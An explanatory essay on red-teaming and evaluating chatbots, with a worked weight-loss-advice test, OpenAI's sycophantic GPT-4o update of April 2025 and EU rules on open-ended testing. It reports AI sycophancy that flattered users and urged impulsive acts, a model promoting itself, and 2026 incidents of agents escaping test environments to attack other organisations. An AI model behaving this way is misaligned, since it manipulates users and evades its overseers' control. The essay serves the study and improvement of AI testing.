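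Whether a chatbot worked out dangerous instructions or memorised them from a web page sometimes doesn't matter for safety, because a person can follow them either way. It does matter for predicting what else the chatbot will do, since a memorised answer suggests little about its ability to help with a new problem.

### One counterexample

One objection is that open-ended probing can disprove a claim that a model never does something. If a developer claims that its model never tells children how to hide an eating disorder, and a tester posing as a child gets such advice in an unplanned conversation, the claim is false, and showing this doesn't require a random sample.

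The objection is correct. The conversation refutes the claim because the developer had already said what the model would never do, and everyone could agree that the model had now done it. Once a team has fixed a claim and a criterion, a single prompt is a directed test because it has a target and an observable result, even if the tester was only exploring when she typed it.

In practice, the tester and the developer often haven't agreed beforehand on what would count against the claim, so a harmful reply can't settle whether it is true. If the reply came with a warning, as nearly all the harmful replies in the 2023 eating-disorder study did, the developer could say it had only promised not to give this advice without one. The tester could stretch the claim just as easily by counting a general remark about privacy as advice on hiding.

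A tester can refute a universal claim with one reply, but she can't do much to confirm it. If the chatbot had refused to answer, the word "never" would have been hardly better justified, since thousands of other ways of asking would remain.

Developers who know this will usually claim only that a failure is rare, and a single counterexample may then support their claim. Suppose that 520 random prompts produce exactly one failure, and the question is whether the true rate is 1% or 0.5%. The team should have seen about five failures at 1%, and between two and three at 0.5%. By Kaur's formula, exactly one failure is about seven times as likely under the lower rate. Someone who saw only the harmful reply would probably think worse of the model, even though the full count favours the lower failure rate.

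## Turning a lead into a directed test

In an invented example, a tester exploring how a chatbot talks about food asks it for a lentil soup recipe. The reply ends with a tip on using less oil "if you're watching your weight", although she hadn't mentioned weight. A few other plain recipe requests that afternoon get similar advice. She can't tell from her log how common this is or what causes it, but she has enough to design a test to find out.

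### Checking the lead

She first sends the soup request again, word for word, in 20 new conversations. Two of the replies contain weight-loss advice, so the first one wasn't a fluke. Repetition matters even more for AI agents, whose results can vary a lot from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives an example in which researchers would need nine runs per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement.

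She then changes one detail of the request at a time and collects 20 replies to each version.

| Change to the soup request | Replies with weight-loss advice |
|---|---|
| None | 2 of 20 |
| Asks for a chocolate cake instead | 3 of 20 |
| Asks for something quick | 2 of 20 |
| User says he is a man | 1 of 20 |
| User says she is a woman | 6 of 20 |

The last two rows suggest that women get more of this advice, but seven failures would split at least this unevenly about 9% of the time even if gender made no difference. She also picked the most striking of several comparisons, which tends to exaggerate a difference. Any real gap is probably smaller than the observed 5% against 30%.

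Before going further, she should write up the lead so that colleagues can use it. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) proposes a standard form. A card lists the risk, who could be harmed and how, the conditions under which the harm occurs, and a sample prompt and reply. For the recipes, the conditions matter most, since the harm depends on who is reading. Derczynski and colleagues recommend leaving the model's name off the card because models change so quickly. That makes sense for a public collection meant to inspire further probing, but the team's own records still need the exact version so that others can reproduce the result.

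### Deciding what to count

"The chatbot makes women feel they should be thinner" is a reasonable worry, but nobody can count it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators of AI should borrow from social scientists, who have spent decades measuring contested ideas such as democracy and ideology. They separate four things that evaluators often run together:

- the background concept, with all the meanings people attach to it
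- the systematised concept, an explicit definition tied to something observable
- the measurement instrument, such as a set of instructions for graders
- the measurements themselves

The background concept in the recipe case covers tips about weight, small portions, salads offered where men would get steak, and praise for self-control. The team narrows it to "unrequested weight-loss advice", meaning any suggestion that a dish, or a change to it, will help the user lose weight or avoid gaining it, when the user hasn't mentioned weight, dieting or health.

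Separating the definition from the instrument lets people argue about the definition without understanding the software. In an example from Wallach and colleagues, evaluators define demeaning text by a list of linguistic patterns. Members of the groups concerned point out that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational". Similarly, a dietitian might tell the recipe team that the definition should include talk of "earning" a dessert.

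A precise definition can still be useless. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives the example of defining undesirable behaviour as any reply that contains the word "hibiscus". Real mistakes are less obvious. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* that a definition may be too vague to settle what counts or so narrow that it excludes real cases, and that evaluators are tempted to define a concept by whatever is easy to measure.

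They also tested whether a language model could draft the definitions. One expert on each of two concepts, hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy, spent about 15 hours comparing two AI drafts with a version based on published research. For hate-based rhetoric, all three versions got the lowest mark for clarity, 1 out of 5. For digital empathy, a draft from a single prompt got 4, while a more elaborate system that simulated a panel of experts got 1. With only one expert per concept, these marks are weak evidence about which method is better, but they do suggest that someone has to edit the draft.

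The team can now hypothesize that the chatbot gives unrequested weight-loss advice more often to users who say they are women than to users who send the same requests but say they are men. This would be false if the rates were equal or if men got more of the advice. "The chatbot treats women differently" would be a poor hypothesis because almost any difference would confirm it.

The recipe team next decides which prompts the claim covers. Wallach and colleagues distinguish outputs that arise in typical use from those that arise when someone attacks the system, and say the reason for measuring should determine the choice. The team cares about ordinary users, so it takes the recipe requests that users sent the product last month, removes personal details, excludes requests that mention weight, dieting or health, and draws 200 at random. It makes two versions of each request, which differ only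 in whether the user is a woman or a man.

A team with an unreleased product has no such requests to draw on. It can't replay conversations from another product either, because what users type depends on the replies they have received. Wallach and colleagues mention simulated users as an alternative that needs careful validation. A test that uses only opening messages avoids much of this problem but misses anything that develops later in a conversation.

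The wording is also a problem because few people mention their gender when they ask for soup, and a chatbot may treat the mention as a hint that gender matters. The team could use "I'm a woman" and "I'm a man" in half the pairs, and more natural phrases, such as "I'm a mum of two" and "I'm a dad of two", in the other half. Templates like these also produced the 11,712 prompts in the eating-disorder experiment.

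### Writing the grading rule

People change their minds about what counts as a failure when they start reading replies. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of developers building automatic graders, calls this "criteria drift". Reading the outputs helped the developers refine their criteria, so it makes sense to write the rule while grading replies. The recipe team should do this with replies from the exploration, then finalize the rule before it sees any test replies.

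One early reply suggests yoghurt instead of cream "for a lighter version", which could be advice about weight or about taste. The team decides that a reply counts only if it mentions body weight, slimming, dieting or cutting calories, so "lighter" alone is not enough. The team also adds a separate category for replies without a recipe, such as one that only asks about allergies.

Searching the replies for certain words would take much less work than having anyone judge them. The table shows what two such searches might find if the true rates were 10% for men and 20% for women.

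| Grading rule | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgement of every reply | 10% | 20% |
| Flag "light", "lean" or "calories" | 37% | 44% |
| Flag only "lose weight" | 9% | 9% |

The search for three words catches all the weight-loss advice in this example, but it also flags 30% of the acceptable replies, because recipes mention light soy sauce and lean mince. These false positives shrink the gap between the groups to seven percentage points, so with 200 replies per group, the team's chance of detecting it falls from about 80% to about 30%.

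The search for "lose weight" misses the gap completely. This could happen if the chatbot usually says "lose weight" to men but uses words like "guilt-free" with women, so that the search finds 90% of the advice to men and only 45% of the advice to women.

A poor rule can also create a false gap. Suppose both groups get weight-loss advice 10% of the time, but the chatbot calls more of the women's dishes "light". If the three-word search wrongly flags 10% of the men's acceptable replies and 25% of the women's, the measured rates will be 19% and about 33%. The team would wrongly report that its hypothesis was confirmed, when the search had only picked up a real difference in the chatbot's vocabulary.

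### Checking the graders

A language model with written instructions would probably grade the recipes better than a word search, but the team has to compare its grades with people's. At least two people should grade the same replies separately, without seeing the model's grades or which version of the request produced each reply.

Some replies have more than one defensible label, and people may still disagree about the yoghurt tip after the team has written its rule. If the form forces them to pick one label, it records a firm answer where there isn't one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) found that common ways of validating graders, which ignore this problem, selected a grader that performed 34% worse than the one selected by the paper's own method. Letting people tick both labels is an easy improvement.

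Once the team knows how often the grader errs, it can correct the results. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that epidemiologists have used since the 1970s for imperfect medical tests:

estimated true rate = (r + s − 1) / (t + s − 1)

where r is the reported rate, t is again the share of real failures that the grader catches and s is the share of acceptable replies that it correctly passes. Suppose people have labelled 100 failures and 100 acceptable replies, and the grader catches 90 of the failures and passes 95 of the acceptable replies. If it then flags 13.5% of the replies to men, the estimate is (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.95 − 1), or 10%. The formula subtracts the false alarms that the team should expect and makes up for the failures that the grader misses.

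Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that accounts for the limited number of human labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) asks evaluators to report the grader's accuracy separately for each model they compare, and warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can put the wrong model ahead. The recipe team compares two groups of users instead of two models, so it should check the grader separately on replies to women and to men.

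For this check, people would have to label almost 700 replies to find 100 failures at failure rates of 10% to 20%, but the whole test has only 400 replies. If the team is running the test only once, people might as well read every reply themselves. A model grader is worth the effort if the team plans to rerun the test on each new version of the chatbot.

### Choosing the sample size

The team wants to be able to tell a rate of 10% from one of 20%. By convention, it accepts a 5% chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist, and wants an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting one this large if it does. The usual approximation for the number of prompts in each group is

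n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. This gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196, so the team rounds up to 200. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) also had 200 per group, and reports 80% power for differences of about this size.

The number depends mostly on the size of the gap.

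| Rates to tell apart | Prompts per group for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 5% and 30% | about 35 |
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 50% and 57% | 796 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,670 |

The first row uses the rates from the tester's 20 replies per version. A team that trusted those rates would collect 35 replies per group, which would give it only about a 20% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 20%. The third row comes from the planning calculation in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026). The last row comes from Kaur. Its figure is higher than the 3,700 for a test that looks only for an improvement, because this test also allows for the new model being worse.

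The formula also assumes independent replies, so sending 20 requests ten times each wouldn't be enough. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* repeated some prompts, so it treated its figure as a rough guide. It used 1,000 different prompts for each part of its benchmark and grouped repeated replies by prompt in the analysis.

### Running the test and reporting the result

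The team writes down its hypothesis, grading rule, sample size and planned analysis. It then sends both versions of the 200 requests, none of which appeared in the exploration. The model grader returns these verdicts on the pairs.

| | Flagged for the man | Not flagged for the man |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for the woman | 14 | 30 |
| Not flagged for the woman | 13 | 143 |

The grader flagged 44 replies to women (22%) and 27 to men (13.5%). In 157 pairs it gave both replies the same verdict, so those pairs show no difference between the groups. In 30 of the other 43, it flagged only the reply to the woman. If gender made no difference, each of the 43 would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 1.4% of the time, which is below the 5% threshold the team had agreed on.

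The gap in the raw verdicts is 8.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.2 to 14.8. Correcting for the grader's errors, and assuming they are equally common for both groups, the team estimates a gap of 10 points, with an interval of roughly 3 to 17. It should report the corrected interval along with the rates, the version of the chatbot, the source of the requests and the grading rule. The summary "Women get twice as much weight-loss advice" would match the estimates but leave out their uncertainty. If the interval had included zero, the team could have concluded that any difference was probably no larger than the ends of the interval, but not that there was no difference.

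Many published comparisons leave out the interval. Chandrahas (2026) used *evalci*, a software library for this kind of analysis, to recheck a public ranking of nine language models on a well-known knowledge test. After a correction for the 36 comparisons that the ranking implies, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models could have been due to chance. The recipe team would face the same problem if it also compared ages, cuisines and languages. The team would do well to name one main comparison in advance and treat the rest as new leads.

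### An early example with false statements

Casper, Lin and colleagues followed much of this sequence in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023). They wanted to find false statements from a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 without starting from an existing definition or grader. They asked the model for interesting facts and discarded the replies that least resembled claims. A program then grouped the rest by similarity, and they drew evenly from each group so that common kinds of statement wouldn't crowd out rare ones. Because rare kinds are overrepresented, the sample doesn't show how often the model was wrong.

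Two people labelled each of 20,000 statements as true or false by common knowledge. The researchers added a third label, "neither", after seeing that many statements, such as "Rainforests are amazing places", were opinions, vague or too obscure. The final labels were 60% true, 22% false and 18% neither. The two labellers agreed on 60.5% of the statements and directly contradicted each other on 11.7%. The labels also record what people believe, which isn't always true. For example, the statement that camels store water in their humps was labelled true.

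Casper and colleagues trained a grader on the labels and compared it with one trained on an existing collection of about 11,500 true and false claims. The latter correctly classified about three-quarters of claims from that collection, but it labeled 61% of GPT-3's statements false, whereas the human labelers marked 22% false.

In the last step, an automated search looked for prompts whose replies a grader would label false. With the grader from the existing collection, the search found a weakness in the grader rather than in the model. The grader labeled 95% of the replies false, but the replies had no apparent tendency to be untrue, and many were violent or abusive text that made no factual claim.

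The grader trained on GPT-3's own statements led the search to political topics and to replies that looked more like misinformation. The evidence for this is thinner because it rests on examples, some of them garbled. In a check, the grader recognised only 44% of the false statements. It was good enough to steer a search, as intended, but not to measure a failure rate.

The researchers also tried ChatGPT as a labeller. It agreed with the human labellers on only 54% of the statements, and on about a quarter of those they had called false. Current models would probably do better, but finding out how much better would require repeating the comparison.

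### Voices and images at OpenAI

OpenAI has turned several of its testers' discoveries into repeatable tests. Its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes work with more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages and tried successive versions of the model from March to June 2024. The company observed the model imitating voices only in "rare instances".

This fault was much easier to define than weight-loss advice, since any voice outside the preset ones counts. OpenAI trained the model on examples in the preset voices and built a classifier that monitors the model's speech and cuts it off if the voice changes. In the company's internal tests, which included clips where the model had copied a voice from the prompt, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. Its alarms were correct 96% of the time in English and 95% in other languages.

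These figures measure the safeguard. The card describes the imitation itself only as "rare" and doesn't give the number of test clips. The 96% might also be much lower in ordinary use. Suppose half the test clips contained a wrong voice. The classifier would then have raised false alarms on about 4% of the normal clips. At that rate, if only one in 1,000 real replies had a wrong voice, about 98% of the alarms would be false. OpenAI acknowledges that the system may cut off more conversations than necessary when people aren't speaking English.

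Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI builds larger tests from its testers' prompts. When testers probed the image generator DALL-E 3 freely, they found gaps in its protections against misleading, sexually explicit and self-harm images. OpenAI then had GPT-4 write many more prompts like theirs. In the finished product, a language model rewrites the user's request before DALL-E 3 draws anything. A GPT-4 classifier therefore checked whether that model refused each forbidden request or changed it enough to comply with the policy.

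Such a test is easy to repeat, so it can show whether an old fault has returned in a new version. Like the testers' logs, it can't show how often users will encounter the fault. This test also ends before the image is generated, so it would miss an acceptable request that led to an unacceptable image. The recipe team could keep its original soup prompt to check new versions for the old fault, as long as it doesn't add the result to those from the 200 random requests.

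### What a single number leaves out

The recipe test started from a worry about how a chatbot makes women feel, but it counts only explicit remarks about weight. The team's definition left out salads, small portions and praise for self-control. That was reasonable, because a test of everything at once would have been hard to grade and harder to interpret. The risk is that people who never saw the definition will think the result settles the original worry. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review in which more than half of the benchmarks relied on contested definitions or none, and slightly less than half came with no reported evidence or argument that they measured what they were said to measure.

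Measuring the rate may also lead a developer who wants a better score to train the chatbot to avoid mentioning weight. The rate for women may then fall to 2% while they still get salads. The training could also make the chatbot less useful to someone who asks for a low-fat recipe on a doctor's advice. Wallach and colleagues treat such consequences as part of a measurement's validity.

One protection is to measure the opposite failure too. When OpenAI trained GPT-4o not to identify people by their voices, it also tested whether the model would still name the speaker of a famous quotation. Correct refusals rose from 83% to 98%, and correct answers from 70% to 83%. The recipe team could add requests that do ask for help with weight and check that the chatbot still gives it.

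Derczynski and colleagues point out that fixed tests degrade as models and language change and as developers learn what the tests contain. The grading rule can become outdated too. *Who Validates the Validators?* notes that any change to the model may bring new kinds of output and shift people's criteria again. For example, a new version of the chatbot might stop mentioning weight and start telling women that they "deserve" dessert after a workout.

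The tester should therefore explore again after the developer has made a fix, ideally before anyone treats the new score as a success. She could start by reading replies that the grader passed, which is how the researchers who built Bloom discovered that an unaltered model was promoting itself. Then she could put the rule aside and ask the chatbot for things the test didn't cover, such as a birthday menu, a packed lunch for a daughter and one for a son, or what to order in a restaurant. If the daughter gets carrot sticks and the son gets a sandwich, she has a new lead that the 200 recipe requests would not have produced.

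## Open-ended probing in release decisions and regulation

The recipe team had time to build a proper test, but a company with a release due in a few days may have to decide whether to go ahead when its only evidence of a problem is a tester's remark that something seems wrong. OpenAI faced this decision in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It released the update, withdrew it within days, and then published a candid account of its mistake.

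### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year in ChatGPT. Each combined many small changes that staff had first tested separately. The April update changed how the model used memory, fresher data and user feedback. It added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the "reward signals", the scores used to train the model.

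OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each change looked beneficial by itself. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

The table shows the checks OpenAI describes.

| Check | What it involves | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
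| Safety evaluations | Mostly tests of harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | No problem reported |
| A/B tests | A small number of users try the new version, and OpenAI compares their ratings and usage | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some testers said it felt slightly off |

OpenAI's staff call the hands-on testing "vibe checks". It resembles open-ended probing, except that testers judge the model's general behaviour rather than focusing on a risk area. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody had explicitly asked these testers to look for it, and some testers were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. OpenAI also had no release test that tracked sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems,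 such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process.

OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It chose to launch, mainly because the users who had tried the update liked it.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a fault that lasted less than a week could affect many people.

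The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy. If people tend to give a thumbs-up to replies that agree with them, training on those ratings makes a model more agreeable, and the agreeableness then looks like an improvement in an A/B test that uses the same kind of rating. The testers had a different standard because they knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. Their vague remark therefore contained information that the users' ratings lacked.

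### How much a vague impression should count

The best argument for taking such a remark seriously is that good results on other tests are only weak evidence against it. A model can improve at maths and coding while becoming more sycophantic, so a long list of good scores shouldn't override a single remark about a behaviour that none of the tests covered. OpenAI concluded afterwards that its testers had been "picking up on a blind spot" in its other evaluations.

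That conclusion benefits from hindsight. The testers said the model seemed "slightly off", not that it was sycophantic, and their remark would have seemed just as perceptive if the update had made ChatGPT cold and abrupt. This is the problem Gelman and Loken describe. OpenAI also doesn't report how often its testers had said the same about updates that caused no trouble, so nobody can tell how informative the remark was.

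Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of updates have a serious fault that no test covers, and that testers flag 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones as slightly off. Out of 100 updates, they would flag three of the five faulty ones and 19 of the 95 sound ones. A flagged update would have about a 14% chance of a serious fault, nearly three times the usual 5%. A company that blocked every flagged update would block about six sound ones for each faulty one.

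A rule that any bad impression blocks a release would also let testers block one because of personal taste. OpenAI acknowledges that vibe checks involve "judgment and taste", and a tester may dislike a new style that most users prefer. The rule could also make testing worse, because managers under pressure to ship would have a reason to choose testers who rarely complain, and testers might keep their doubts to themselves if voicing one meant cancelling months of colleagues' work.

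It seems best to let a tester's impression trigger a short investigation instead of a veto. The tester could look for the conversations that bothered her and send the same messages to the old version. If a pattern appears, the team could turn it into a directed test, as with the recipes. On the invented figures, testers would flag 22% of updates, or about one a year at OpenAI's pace at the time. Delaying each flagged update by a few days is worth it to catch more than half of the serious faults, provided the testers can recognise them when they investigate.

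The weight given to a vague doubt should also depend on whether the company can undo the release. OpenAI could replace a faulty version of ChatGPT in a day. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall the copies that people have downloaded, so a vague doubt should delay an open-weight release for longer.

### What OpenAI promised to change

In its account of 2 May 2025, OpenAI announced several changes:

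- It would formally treat problems with behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or personality, as possible reasons to block a launch.
- It would block launches on the basis of indirect measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision.
- It would add sycophancy tests to the release process and broaden its other evaluations.
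- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The sycophancy tests should help catch the same fault if it returns. The commitment to act on qualitative signals matters more for faults that nobody has yet thought to test for. But OpenAI didn't specify how strong a signal must be or who would decide. This avoids giving every tester a veto but makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the company is keeping its promise.

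The new rules for behaviour also fill a gap in which models get tested and how. OpenAI says it red-teams frontier models and risky new products. It had expected the April release to be "a fairly subtle update", which suggests it would not have thought a large round of outside testing necessary.

### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm that arises specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models. To help companies comply, independent experts drafted the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires open-ended testing.

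A company that signs this chapter must identify the systemic risks from its model, analyse each one, decide whether the risks are acceptable, and add safeguards if they aren't. Measure 3.2 requires the model evaluations in the analysis stage to include open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". Red teaming appears only in a list of examples, so a signatory could choose other methods instead.

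The requirement applies only to risks that the company has already identified. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also list other possible risks, using examples that include public mental health and discrimination, but it can compile this list from research, past incidents and information about similar models. Measure 3.2 does not require it to probe the model for kinds of harm that are missing from the list. However, Samwald and colleagues expect companies to repeat and overlap these steps, so an unexpected finding in one analysis could lead to a new entry.

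Many of the harms that testers find in ordinary conversations may fall outside the Code, because a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Pucci and colleagues found unsafe advice about food in small models from 2024, so a company could reasonably argue that this harm doesn't qualify. Sycophancy is a closer case, since a company might list it as a threat to public mental health. Even then, an update like the one in April 2025 wouldn't automatically lead to a full new assessment.

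Measure 3.2 is also hard to reconcile with the Code's requirement that evaluations be rigorous, reproducible and informative about the model's behaviour outside the test. The suggested ways to show rigour include large samples and statistical power calculations. A tester who bases each prompt on the previous reply can't offer either. Samwald and colleagues accept that the evidence will differ between methods, but they give no separate standard for open-ended testing. A sensible approach would be to require testers to keep thorough records of their probing and to apply the statistical requirements only to the directed tests that follow.

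Their suggested qualifications for evaluators, such as a doctorate or three years of relevant work, might also exclude people who know a harm from experience. Companies can still consult them through interviews or community meetings, which are listed as ways to gather background information.

Under the Code, a signatory deciding whether a risk is acceptable must consider what its analysis found, including any leads from open-ended testing. It must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty, such as the possibility that the tests didn't draw out everything the model can do. A signatory can't ignore a lead because it hasn't been measured, but the Code has no rule for how much weight to give it.

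The company must explain its decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report has to include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any transcripts that materially affected the company's understanding of a risk. If 3% of the exchanges in a log of open-ended probing contain a failure, five random ones have only about a 14% chance of including a failure, so regulators also need to see the exchanges that worried the testers. The random samples help regulators avoid mistaking those exchanges for typical ones.

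### Legal force and enforcement

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta isn't on the list. Following the Code helps a company show that it complies with the AI Act but isn't conclusive proof.

Companies that don't sign the Code must still comply with the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they must show how they comply by other means, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's. They can also expect more requests for information. The requirement for open-ended testing could therefore influence companies that never signed, since they might have to explain what they do instead. Signatories can withdraw at any time, but they would then be in the same position.

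artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives the timetable. The duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, enforcement began a year later, and companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. The AI Office can now request documents, run its own evaluations and demand corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

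The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The requests covered safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Questions about safety could cover open-ended testing, but there seems to have been no public case yet over a company's failure to do it.

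The first major dispute concerns incidents during testing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had got out of test environments and attacked other organisations. Bloomberg's December article *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expected the European Commission to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's annual sales.

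Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who replied that the rules don't apply during testing unless the model gets out and affects the EU market. If the official's view prevails, companies will need to be particularly careful with open-ended tests of agents, because the test environment has to contain even behaviour that nobody predicted.

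### What companies promise in their own frameworks

Many developers have also published safety frameworks, policies that describe how they identify and control catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 of them for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Within each area, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important.

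The scale for each criterion runs from 0%, when a framework doesn't mention the practice, to 100%, when it meets the highest possible standard. A score of 10% means that the framework barely acknowledges the practice. All 12 companies scored between 0% and 10% on the criterion for finding unknown risks through open-ended red teaming. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 suggested that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA mentioned testing for "emerging risks". None described a process for finding new categories of risk.

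The table shows the scores for identifying risks, the area to which this criterion belongs, and the overall scores.

| Company | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 11% |
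| Naver | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 8% |

A framework that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall. On unknown risks, copying a competitor would hardly help, because the highest existing score is 10%.

These scores measure written commitments, which can differ greatly from what a company does. Microsoft scored 7% for identifying risks, although its red team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. Stelling and colleagues didn't count Anthropic's open-ended red teaming in 2022, for example, because they couldn't tell from a research paper whether the company still did it. They acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. They assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

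A written commitment still matters, because a company can quietly drop a practice that it never promised to continue. But a California law, SB-53, may discourage such promises by making a large developer liable for up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. A company that promises open-ended testing and then skips it risks a fine, which it could avoid by testing without making the promise. The EU avoids some of this problem by asking every company that signs the safety chapter to do the same testing.

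### Reassurance or information

Requiring companies to do open-ended testing doesn't guarantee that the results will affect their decisions. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six red-teaming exercises, including those on GPT-4 and Bing Chat, and surveyed 104 research papers. It found no agreement on what red teaming is, how to do it or what to report. Companies published examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether the developers had fixed the problems. The paper argues that presenting red teaming as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them.

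Testers found problems in all six cases, but none of these findings led a developer to withhold the model. One possible reason is that a company's own testers are reluctant to recommend blocking a release, while outside testers are willing to recommend it but can't enforce it. In OpenAI's case, staff did raise a doubt, but the company overruled them.

This finding is weaker evidence than it sounds because Feffer and colleagues looked for cases in public reports and news stories, and companies are more likely to publicise the testing of models they release than of models they abandon. Fixing a problem and then releasing the model can also be the right response. It would be more useful to know how often testers' findings delayed a release or changed the model, but the published accounts rarely contain enough detail to tell.

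Testing that critics call theatre can still be useful. Feffer and colleagues found that in every case red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The problem arises when a company presents it as proof of safety. Microsoft warns against treating examples as a measure of how common a harm is, and Feffer and colleagues similarly note that companies don't appear to plan red teaming as a comprehensive measure of risk. They recommend disclosing enough detail for readers to see which harms the testers investigated, and naming any important areas that the testers knowingly left out.

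Readers learn almost nothing from a company's statement that "experts red-teamed the model before release". The company could instead write, for example, that 12 testers spent a week probing a named version about health and body image, found three kinds of failure, and didn't test languages other than English. It could add that it had fixed two of them and released the model with the third, and explain why. It might have to withhold some transcripts that would help attackers, but readers would know what the testers had found and could dispute the decision to release.
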